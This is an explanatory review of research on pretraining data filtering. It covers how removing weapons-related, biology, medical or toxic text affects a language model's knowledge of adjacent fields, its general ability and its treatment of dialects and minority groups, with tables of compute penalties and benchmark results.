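Chen and colleagues tested harmless ability with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, the whole of MMLU, and mathematics. For prose and computer code, they measured perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy loss). At the selected threshold, they found no significant drop in performance on any of these. Across all the thresholds they tried, the only exception was mathematics. Its results were worse at some thresholds and better at others, which they attribute to noise.

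The team tested chemistry and biology questions because these subjects are close to the weapons-related text being filtered, which makes them vulnerable to an overly aggressive filter. When the filter was too aggressive, harmless science suffered most. This is the clearest evidence from either study that filtering weapons-related text can damage a model's knowledge of harmless science. The damage depends on the filter's threshold, so the result of "no significant drop" applies only to one setting of one filter.

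It is unclear how large a drop would have counted as significant. Chen and colleagues present results on the harmless tests only as charts, without giving accuracies in the text. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't say how much of the data the filter removed. If the model was also close to guessing on the science questions, losing a third of what it knew would have lowered its score by only a few points.

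Their science test and the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used both consist of multiple-choice exam questions. Neither measures research-level knowledge of toxicology, nuclear medicine or infectious disease, where harmless work comes closest to the material the filter targets.

### Too much filtering or too little

O'Brien and colleagues instead came to think that developers more often need to worry about filtering too little than too much. They were surprised that removing almost a tenth of the data had so little effect on most benchmarks.

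Results from their own models partly support this view. The model trained with the very light filter scored 38.0% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio and 29.4% on the other version. A stricter classifier threshold, used throughout training, lowered these scores to 35.3% and 25.7%, while MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. Within this range, stricter filtering removed measurable target knowledge that the light filter had left in the model, without clearly lowering scores on the general tests.

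However, the tests were much better at detecting leftover hazardous knowledge than lost harmless knowledge. WMDP-Bio has over a thousand questions on the narrow subject the filter was meant to remove, but no comparable test measured the specialised harmless knowledge around it. Chen and colleagues, who looked specifically at the trade-off with nearby science, did find a loss there once they filtered aggressively enough. The evidence supports the preference for more filtering if the developer mainly cares about general ability, but it is much weaker for a developer whose users include doctors and biologists.

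O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

Later work has used the released models for other purposes. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates which training data influenced a model's behaviour. In one demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the papers behind WMDP-Bio, and estimated how much each token helped the model answer WMDP-Bio questions. Repeating the training without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was left out.

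An increase of 0.062 is small, and the method had access to the test when it chose the tokens. But the difference suggests that useful information is unevenly spread even within papers on the target subject, so a more precise filter might keep much of the surrounding biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in models of protein sequences, not what text models know about biology. Nobody appears to have published separate virology, genetics or medicine scores for the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models, although the models and suitable exam questions are public.

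## What happens to adjacent fields when a whole field is filtered out?

Filtering out a whole field also makes models worse at adjacent fields, though much less than at the field itself. Weapons-related text is a small part of any corpus, so the effect that removing it has on a model's knowledge of harmless science is hard to distinguish from chance. Removing all biology or all medical text has a larger effect, which researchers can measure in models small enough to train many times.

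### Biology removed from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They sorted the articles with Wikipedia's own classification service, which covers 64 topics, and gave each article the one topic it matched best. Biology articles contained 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers compared an unfiltered model with models trained after one of two filters:

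- The weak filter removes only the biology articles.
- The strict filter also removes articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these are the most likely to contain biology.

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so other articles took the place of the removed ones. (A third approach in the experiment, selective gradient masking, keeps the biology articles but confines what the model learns from them to parts that the researchers later delete.)

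The researchers tested the models on 5,000 held-out articles from each topic and averaged the loss over three training runs. Before measuring the loss, they made a small correction to the overall probability each model gives each token, fitted on biology and other text together. This should make the loss depend more on what the model has learned about the subject. Without the correction, a model that had never trained on biology might have a high loss mainly because words like "genus" were rare in its training data.

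### Turning loss into a compute penalty

To express the differences in loss as compute penalties, the researchers trained unfiltered models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They then fitted one curve for biology, another for the adjacent subjects and another for general subjects, each of the form

ℓ = α × C^(−β)

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants. For a filtered model with loss ℓ_f, the curve gives the compute at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss:

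C_eq = (α / ℓ_f)^(1/β)

The compute penalty compares this with the compute that the filtered model used:

compute penalty = 1 − C_eq / C

The table lists each published penalty and the size of the unfiltered model that would do equally well, calculated here as 254 million × √(1 − penalty). The formula uses a square root because larger models in this series also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size.

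| Test subjects | Weak filter: penalty | Equivalent unfiltered model | Strict filter: penalty | Equivalent unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 57 million | 96% | 51 million |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 245 million | 67% | 146 million |
| General subjects | −10% | 266 million | −15% | 272 million |

A penalty of 67% is easy to misread as a need for 67% more compute. It means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 67% less, or about a third of the compute. The filtered model therefore used about three times as much as necessary. In general,

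multiple = 1 / (1 − penalty)

A penalty of 7% corresponds to a multiple of 1.08, 95% to 20 and 96% to 25. Small differences between penalties near 100%, including those from rounding, can therefore change the multiple a lot.

How much extra training the filtered model would need to catch up depends on how fast it improves, which the multiple doesn't measure. A model trained without biology articles may learn biology so slowly that 20 times the compute would not be enough.

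### What the neighbours lost

The weak filter's 7% penalty is the better measure of collateral loss because this filter leaves the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment in the training data. Most of the strict filter's 67% penalty probably comes from removing the subjects that the test covers.

The 7% loss slightly understates the harm, because adjacent subjects also benefited from the text that replaced biology. General subjects, which had the same benefit, ended up at 110% of the original compute, while adjacent subjects ended up at 93%, about 15% lower (0.93 / 1.10 = 0.85).

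Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would do more damage, because the articles on medicine and chemistry still contain some biology that supports the rest of their content. The 7% loss is also an average over three subjects. Medicine probably depends on biology more than earth science does, so the loss in medicine alone may have been larger.

Despite the much larger loss, the strict filter weakened biology only slightly more than the weak filter did, reducing the equivalent compute for biology from 5% to 4%. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on a mix of biology and other text, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million biology tokens to match the unfiltered model's biology loss, and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million. A developer who wants to offer a useful medical model would have little reason to use the strict filter. Someone who cannot tolerate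 any remaining biology might still prefer it, especially for a large model that can learn from a few missed passages.

The researchers repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects. They report that the results closely resembled those for biology, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the sciences.

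### Why general knowledge improved

Filtering appears to have improved general knowledge by the equivalent of 10% to 15% more training compute. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the general text that replaced the removed articles.

With the weak filter, the extra training text on other subjects explains only part of the gain. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, so replacing it gave the other subjects about 4% more text, less than half of the measured 10% gain. The filtered model may also have had more capacity for other subjects because it did not have to learn biology. Small errors in the measured loss could explain some of the difference too, because loss changes slowly with compute. If β were 0.1, for example, a 1% error in the loss would change the equivalent compute by about 10%.

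A negative penalty therefore isn't evidence that biology articles harm general knowledge. A developer who removed the articles without replacing them might find no improvement.

### Medicine removed from educational web text

Rathi and Radford filtered at a finer scale and trained a wider range of model sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, while trying to keep biology. They chose educational pages because even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text.

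The definition of medicine follows the topics in three medical exams. It includes symptoms and treatments, but also human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics. It excludes psychology, public health, and biochemistry or genetics without a medical use. The filter therefore targets several of the areas of biology closest to medicine, such as virology and immunology, and this makes the rest of biology easier to preserve.

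To filter individual words, the researchers needed labels for individual tokens, which nobody could produce by hand at this scale. They made them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's activations into many separate features. Some features respond mainly to one subject, such as drug research. The work had four steps:

1. Language models described the features and picked out the medical ones, which left about 600 after unreliable descriptions had gone.
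2. The researchers labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
4. They trained a small, cheap classifier on these labels and ran it over the training data.

The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. On web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.894 against the autoencoder's labels.

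### How masking and removal work

Loss masking gives each token a weight m in the training loss, which is 0 for tokens that the classifier flags and 1 for the rest:

L = −Σ m_t × log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Suppose the text is "The flood spread cholera through the valley" and the classifier flags "cholera". The model still predicts a word after "spread", but training ignores that prediction. Training does count the prediction of "through", which the model makes after reading "cholera". The model never learns to produce the word "cholera", but it may learn that cholera is something that spreads.

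Token removal uses the same weights and also replaces "cholera" with a neutral placeholder in the model's input. The model has to predict "through" without the flagged word in its context, so it can't learn anything from that word. It may also learn a little less about floods, because the sentence is now missing a word.

### Less harm to biology at the same medical loss

Any filter can preserve biology knowledge by removing very little, so a fair comparison has to be between filters that reduce medical knowledge equally. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models using document-level and token-level filtering, varying the threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then measured the loss on medical papers from PubMed and biology papers from bioRxiv. At any given medical loss, token-level filtering gave a lower biology loss than document-level filtering.

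Medical text is spread across most documents, which helps explain this result. According to the classifier, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than 10% medical. The remaining roughly 40% contained some medical tokens, but no more than 10%, so a document filter had to either remove the whole document or leave those tokens in. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but the labelling method found only half of the tokens in them to be medical, so removing these documents discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text.

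*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* by Marosi and Antal (2026) suggests that masking's advantage over dropping whole documents comes mainly from catching the right tokens, and less from masking itself. They trained small models to predict chess moves and withheld examples of how to get out of check. Dropping every game that contained a check delayed learning this skill 78% to 87% as much as masking the relevant moves, when both methods left the same share of examples. Chess games are very different from web pages, but the comparison separates the effect of the removal method from the effect of the amount removed.

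The biology test that Rathi and Radford used may also make token-level filtering look better than it is. They cleaned their biology and medicine test papers by removing documents that belonged to the other subject, then removing unrelated tokens with the same method that had produced the training labels. The biology loss therefore probably leaves out many words that biology shares with medicine, such as disease names in a paper about cells, and a filtered model is most likely to do badly on those words.

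### A separate comparison

Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine by document and by token, and measured the effect on biology by the loss on correct answers to exam questions. The document filter removed 20% of the tokens. The token filter replaced 15% with placeholders, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

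| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token-level filtering did about twice as much damage to medicine as the other filter, but it also did more damage to biology at every size. For both filters, the harm to biology was between 24% and 35% of the harm to medicine, and the two percentages were within two points of each other at each size, so token-level filtering was hardly more selective by this measure.

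This doesn't refute the result from the threshold sweep, because the two filters in the table did not reach the same medical loss. A document filter would have to remove much more text to match the token filter's medical loss, and its harm to biology might then grow faster than its harm to medicine. But the table shows that a developer who switches from document to token filtering at a similar removal rate can't expect less harm to biology.

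The harm to biology also doesn't appear to shrink as the models grow. With document-level filtering, it was 0.49 in the smallest model, 0.44 in the largest, and lower in between. With token-level filtering, it was highest in the largest model, though that model also had more of its tokens removed.

### Exam questions and written answers

Rathi and Radford also trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, using about 122,000 examples from general tests. The filtered models scored close to guessing on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Token-level filtering lowered scores more than document-level filtering on the licensing questions and on the medical subjects of MMLU.

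Their descriptions of the effect on biology differ slightly. In the main text, they report no noticeable loss on any subject they wanted to preserve, but in the caption of the chart showing the same results, they write that token-level filtering slightly lowered biology scores and didn't affect other subjects.

The difference matters less than it may seem, because the test could not reliably measure a change of a few points. If it used the same 454 MMLU biology questions as O'Brien and colleagues, chance could produce a slight drop or make a real drop of several points look slight. The exam results rule out a collapse in biology performance, but they are consistent with the moderate harm that Glarou and Jaggi found when they measured loss.

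The researchers also had the models answer common health questions, and used Claude Sonnet 4, a larger language model, to assess whether each answer was relevant, in fluent English and factually correct. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model answered contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking answered bullying, peer pressure and social media.

The summary figures for this test also differ between the main text and the caption. In the main text, the token-filtered models are four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model and ten times less correct. In the caption, they are three times less coherent and relevant and up to twenty times less correct. "Up to" may refer to the worse of the two token-level methods, which could explain the difference in the correctness figures but not in the others. Both sets of figures show a severe loss,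 but they are too imprecise to use in an estimate.

Correctness is also a lenient measure here, because the judge could mark an answer as correct if its statements were true, even if they did not answer the question.

On ordinary instructions without medical content, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. The researchers report a very slight drop, measured on a single training run. They did not run a written test in biology, so the only evidence that the models kept their knowledge of biology is the multiple-choice scores and the loss on cleaned text.

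### The slowdown of 7,000 times

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford report that token removal slowed the learning of medicine by more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document-level filtering. They calculate this in much the same way as the compute penalty, but start from a ratio:

relative compute = C_b / C_f

where C_f is the compute used for the filtered model and C_b is the compute at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text. For token removal, this ratio is less than 1/7,000, and the reported slowdown is its inverse.

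Expressed as compute penalties, the two results would be about 97% for document filtering and 99.99% for token removal. The document result is close to the Wikipedia one, where removing biology articles gave a penalty of 95%, or a 20-fold slowdown. The models and data differ, but both experiments suggest that dropping whole documents about a field makes learning it tens of times less efficient.

The figure of 7,000 is much less certain than the figure of 30, because the researchers seem to have extended the curve beyond the models they trained. Training text grew roughly in proportion to model size, so the largest unfiltered model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, (1,816 / 61)² ≈ 890. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest in the series, which has 61 million. A 30-fold slowdown is well inside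 the measured range.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 also overstates the difference in useful knowledge. Models from both kinds of filtering scored close to chance on two of the medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall further. But some of the difference is real, because token removal made written answers noticeably worse than document-level filtering did.

The slowdown also depends on filtering from the start of training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, delaying loss masking until 40% of the way through training made the masking about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the later phases, perhaps to keep more biology, would probably get a much weaker effect on the target.

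### Why the gap in the target field grows with scale

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones, so the gap between them widened with size. Marosi and Antal offer an explanation based on their chess models. A model can learn a skill from direct examples and, to some extent, from the rest of its training data. As models improve, the rest of the data contributes less relative to what direct examples would have added.

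Their formula describes how far withholding examples lowers the odds of a correct answer:

odds with filtering / odds without filtering = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here f is the fraction of direct examples that remains, and τ is how much a model learns from the rest of the data relative to direct examples. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 in weaker models to about 0.015 in stronger ones. The table shows the formula's results for these two values.

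| Examples that remain | Odds in a weaker model (τ = 0.15) | Odds in a stronger model (τ = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% of normal | 1.5% of normal |
| 10% | 22% of normal | 11% of normal |
| 90% | 91% of normal | 90% of normal |

The gap keeps growing if a filter catches everything, but soon stops growing if the filter misses 10% of the examples. This could explain part of the difference between token removal and document-level filtering, since document filters leave scattered medical tokens in the data.

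The last row is a rough estimate of how much an adjacent field might lose if a tenth of its own text were removed by mistake. The loss is modest and barely changes as the model improves, which fits Glarou and Jaggi's measurements of biology losses, which showed no trend. But the formula covers only the loss of a field's own examples, and leaves out the further harm to biology when a model no longer learns the medical facts that help it understand biology.

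The formula has also been accurate for only some of the skills tested. It worked without adjustment for getting out of check in chess, and for naming the capitals of countries in a language model with 7 billion parameters. For five skills in other small models, its predictions were off by between 0.26 and 0.80 in the logarithm of the odds, and an error of 0.80 makes the odds wrong by a factor of more than two. Marosi and Antal got a better fit for these five only by adding values estimated from the data.

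### Small models and broad targets

Both teams filtered data for models far smaller than the strongest in use, and trained them on relatively little text for their size. Shilov and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Longer training would give a filtered model more chances to learn harmless biology from the remaining text, but it would also let an unfiltered model learn specialised biology that these small models never learned. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

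The targets are also much broader than weapons knowledge. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia tokens, and Shilov and colleagues think a truly dangerous subject would probably make up less. A narrower filter removes less text and should do less harm to biology as a whole. But the harmless topics closest to a narrow target are much more similar to it than chemistry is to biology. A filter for dangerous virology has to separate papers from the same journals, often about the same viruses, so the loss in harmless virology could be far larger than the 7% loss in the Wikipedia experiment.

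Rathi and Radford could measure medicine and biology separately because the two fields have their own exams and archives of papers. Harmless and hazardous virology aren't divided this way, so a developer would first have to build a test for the harmless part. The Wikipedia models were also too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, the public test of weapons-related knowledge, so neither experiment shows how much harmless science a developer would lose by removing that knowledge.

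## What is lost when toxic text is filtered out?

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data makes a model less likely to write insults, threats and obscenities. It also makes the model worse at recognising them, somewhat worse at answering ordinary questions, and worse at predicting African-American English and text about minorities. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models with about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the strongest models in use.

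A toxicity filter removes text on many subjects, because the same slur can appear in a novel, a court judgment and a forum thread. Toxic text has no single closely related field, as medicine has biology, so researchers have looked for losses across a wide range of tests.

### Filtering at five strengths

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two corpora. These were the web corpus C4, without its original blocklist, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources including books, research papers and computer code. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a public classifier trained on forum comments.

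The researchers removed documents above one of five toxicity thresholds. For comparison, they applied C4's blocklist and an inverse filter that removed only the least toxic documents. The table shows the results for C4 as percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Filter | Text removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 2% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
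| Threshold 0.9 | 5% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 14% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 24% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 39% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Blocklist | 21% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |
| Inverse filter | 8% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

When a model continued a harmless prompt 25 times, the strictest filter lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 41.8% to 19.8%. Perspective API both filtered the training data and scored the output, which may exaggerate the improvement. The blocklist reduced toxicity about as much as the 0.7 threshold but removed about 50% more text.

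On the Pile, the strictest filter removed 40% of the text, reduced toxic output by 31% and lowered recognition by 2.7%.

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so small differences may be due to chance. Their two sets of recognition scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points, so a change of 1% or 2% is weak evidence by itself. But recognition fell further with every stricter threshold on both corpora, which would be unlikely if filtering had no effect.

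### Recognising toxic text

To test how well each model recognised toxic text, the researchers fine-tuned it on labelled examples from a dataset and tested it on other examples from the same dataset. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

Most of the loss was on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech and harmless text written to mislead classifiers. The strictest C4 filter lowered the model's scores on DynaHate's two test sets from 89.0% to 82.1% and from 84.2% to 75.6%. The second drop was a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on the other two datasets fell by less than two percentage points.

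In an earlier experiment, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a simple toxicity classifier on the internal activations of models with 1.4 billion parameters. Its F1 score was 0.78 for an unfiltered model and 0.73 for their most heavily filtered one. This suggests that the filtered model's activations separated toxic from harmless text less clearly. (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports the opposite change after adding text from the forum 4chan, with consequences for steering.)

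Rathi and Radford offer a possible explanation. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Most of the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text, so a model trained without toxic text has to tell the toxic use of a familiar word from the harmless one after seeing few examples of the toxic use.

The loss matters most to developers who want the model to moderate content or check its own output, and less to those who use a separate classifier for these tasks.

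### General knowledge

Longpre and colleagues found that the loss in question answering varied by subject. At the 0.5 threshold, scores fell by 4.2% on questions based on Wikipedia, 3.3% on biomedical questions, 2.4% on questions based on other web text and only 0.3% on common-sense questions.

They suggest that the models may have done worse simply because filtering left less training data. This is less likely to be the whole explanation given their results with a quality filter, which removes documents that don't resemble Wikipedia, books and similar sources. Removing 27% of C4 with the quality filter raised average question-answering scores by 1.2%, whereas removing 24% with a toxicity filter lowered them by 2.0%. Both models appear to have trained for the same number of steps, so they probably repeated some text instead of training for less time. A model trained on C4 with a random quarter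 removed would have been a better comparison, because quality filters tend to remove text that models learn little from.

Toxicity filters also remove some very useful text. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, because many contain strong language and erotic scenes, but they also scored well for quality. Leaving out the books, which made up only 7% of the data, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%. On C4, the strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the text and lowered scores by the same amount.

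The quality filter had the opposite effect, raising toxic output by 7% to 11%. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, provide a possible reason. They applied two quality filters to sentences from recent web pages. One removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the flagged share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore end up with a more toxic model. A more recent paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (ICML 2026), again finds that quality filters improve performance on practical tasks.

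Welbl and colleagues measured general ability by cross-entropy loss. They took a version of C4 already filtered by the blocklist and filtered it further at three much lower Perspective thresholds. The table shows the loss on the least toxic C4 documents (scores below 0.1), the most toxic ones (0.5 or above) and Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Documents kept | Least toxic text | Most toxic text | Wikipedia |
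|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no further filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million parameters, no further filter | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

Removing 43% of the documents hardly affected the loss on the least toxic text, but raised it by 0.10 on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result is a better guide to general ability, because the least toxic documents are the kind the filter keeps. With the strictest filter, the model predicted text roughly as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. That filter also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters nevertheless found the filtered model's writing about as grammatical and comprehensible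 as the unfiltered model's.

The thresholds in these two experiments aren't comparable. Only 0.6% of documents in Welbl and colleagues' version of C4 scored 0.5 or more, while Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of the text in their version at that threshold. The blocklist probably explains part of the difference. A developer who borrows a threshold from a paper should first check how much text it removes from their own corpus.

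A developer who only wants less toxic output may not need to filter the training data. Welbl and colleagues also had a model trained on unfiltered data generate up to four continuations, and used a classifier to choose an acceptable one. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts was 87% with no filter, 41% with the strictest training filter and 31% with this output filter. An output filter leaves the model's knowledge intact, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the filter off.

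### Unequal losses across dialects and groups

The blocklist used for C4 removed some groups' writing at much higher rates than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared the corpus before and after this step, using a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The list removed 42% of documents in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. "Hispanic-aligned" and "White-aligned" describe English typical of tweets from areas with many Hispanic or white residents, respectively.

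African-American English made up 0.07% of documents in the corpus after blocklist filtering, which implies about 0.11% before. A model trained without the blocklist would therefore still have seen little of the dialect, assuming that the tool used to identify it, which was built for tweets, also works on web pages.

Much of what the list removed was harmless. When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed documents by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than documents that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In samples of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

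The blocklist also removed mostly long documents. According to the published totals, it cut 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, so the average removed document was more than three times as long as the average remaining one.

The researchers did not train any models, but Welbl and colleagues did, and found that theirs got worse in corresponding ways. Before further filtering, their model's loss on Wikipedia sentences was almost the same for female actors (3.414) as for male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for the women. Filtering also raised the loss more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, although the original model had predicted the text about Hispanic Americans better. On tweets, the loss rose more for African-American English than for White-aligned English, widening a gap that was already large (5.53 against 4.77).

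Filtering also benefited speakers of African-American English. Human raters rated 11% of the original model's continuations of tweets in that dialect as toxic, compared with 2% for the most heavily filtered model. For White-aligned English, the figure fell from 10% to 4%. These percentages come from only 100 continuations per group, so the difference between dialects could easily be due to chance.

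Welbl and colleagues also warn that loss can hide unequal treatment. They show that if an output filter accepts any given text with probability at least ε, then for a document of n tokens,

increase in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) × ln ε

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of 100-token passages about women and accepts everything else. The loss per token on those passages rises by at most 4.6/100, or about 0.05, even though the system almost never writes about women. This formula applies only to output filters, but the researchers advise similar caution when using loss to judge training filters. A large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small difference doesn't show that the model treats them equally.

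### Why classifiers flag harmless text about minorities

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) traces these losses to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. The study covers four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining, including further training on non-toxic text, steering and output filtering, so its measurements don't show how much harm a pretraining filter would do. But such filters often rely on classifiers with the same problem.

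Annotators who don't know African-American English sometimes mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in comments that annotators correctly label as toxic. A classifier trained on these labels can learn a spurious correlation, treating the dialect or the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

Suppose 10% of labelled comments are toxic, and "gay" appears in 5% of the toxic comments and 1% of the harmless ones. About 36% of comments containing the word are then toxic. A classifier that relied on this word alone would give a score of 0.36 to a wedding announcement that contained it, which is high enough for removal at the strictest threshold Longpre and colleagues used.

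Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. With the steering method, it rose by a factor of 2.1 for White-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets mentioning minorities (increases in loss of about 0.7 and 1.5). To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets that expressed the same content in African-American and White-aligned English. Perplexity rose disproportionately on the African-American versions, which a difference in subject can't explain, and stronger detoxification widened the gap.

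The bias also affects tests of whether detoxification has worked. Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5 from their most heavily filtered model contained the word "gay". Human raters judged that most of the highest-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models were harmless. A developer who kept filtering until the automatic score reached zero might mainly be removing harmless mentions of minorities.

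### Filters on recent web text

Stranisci and Hardmeier used more recent data, five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl. They identified people named on these pages, looked up their gender and origin in the public database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions of them each of seven filters removed.

Both word lists and all three toxicity classifiers usually removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and never less often. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from former colonies or from minorities such as African Americans, the rates were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Perspective API removed mentions of women and men at almost the same rate, but it removed very little at the high threshold of 0.8.

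Some of these removals were probably intended, since the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The method covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't show how the filters treat ordinary people's writing or dialect.

Toxicity classifiers can flag different text. Of the sentences flagged by a classifier used for Dolma, an openly documented corpus, only 36% were also flagged by a classifier used for the Pile. The losses that Longpre and colleagues measured with Perspective API may therefore not apply when a developer uses a different classifier.

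A more precise filter might avoid some of these losses. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces a classifier trained to distinguish pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages with toxic intent. A filter like this could keep a history of racist propaganda while removing the propaganda itself. But it would not prevent all the losses, because a model may need examples of real abuse to learn to recognise abuse.

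### What post-training might repair

Longpre and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore the ability to recognise toxicity. They fine-tuned each model on labelled toxic and harmless text for 10,000 steps of 128 examples before testing it, and the heavily filtered models still did worse. They give no scores from before fine-tuning, so it may have restored part of the lost ability. Modern post-training is much broader than fine-tuning on a single dataset, and might restore more in a larger model.

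The models were also fine-tuned before the question-answering tests, and a gap remained there too. This fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to answer questions and can't supply every fact that the filter removed. Training on the harmless parts of the removed documents would address the gap more directly. It might work quickly, as it did for medical text in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but they did not test toxicity filters.

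Welbl and colleagues measured the losses for dialects and minority groups but did not try to repair them. Further training on harmless African-American English might help, if the developer can find enough of it. The choice of text would matter, because Xu and colleagues made GPT-2 worse at this dialect by fine-tuning it on comments labelled non-toxic. A developer who uses the same biased labels for filtering and post-training could therefore make the model even worse at the dialect.

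## Does keeping some toxic text make a model easier to detoxify?

In small models, adding toxic text to the pretraining data can make later detoxification work better, although the model is more toxic before detoxification. The main evidence is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a clean web corpus mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. After detoxification by steering, the model trained on the best mixture produced much less toxic text than the model trained on the clean corpus alone. A developer who stops filtering an ordinary web corpus may not get the same benefit.

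### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their internal activations. A model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some of the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues suspected that concepts rare in the training data overlap more with others. If toxicity is rare in the data, pushing a model's activations away from the toxicity direction would also disturb unrelated abilities.

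They measure the overlap as entanglement. If v_i is a vector of length 1 along the direction of feature i, the entanglement of that feature is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

The dot product of two such unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere with each other. If a direction has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations one unit along it also moves them 0.8 units along (or against) the most similar direction.

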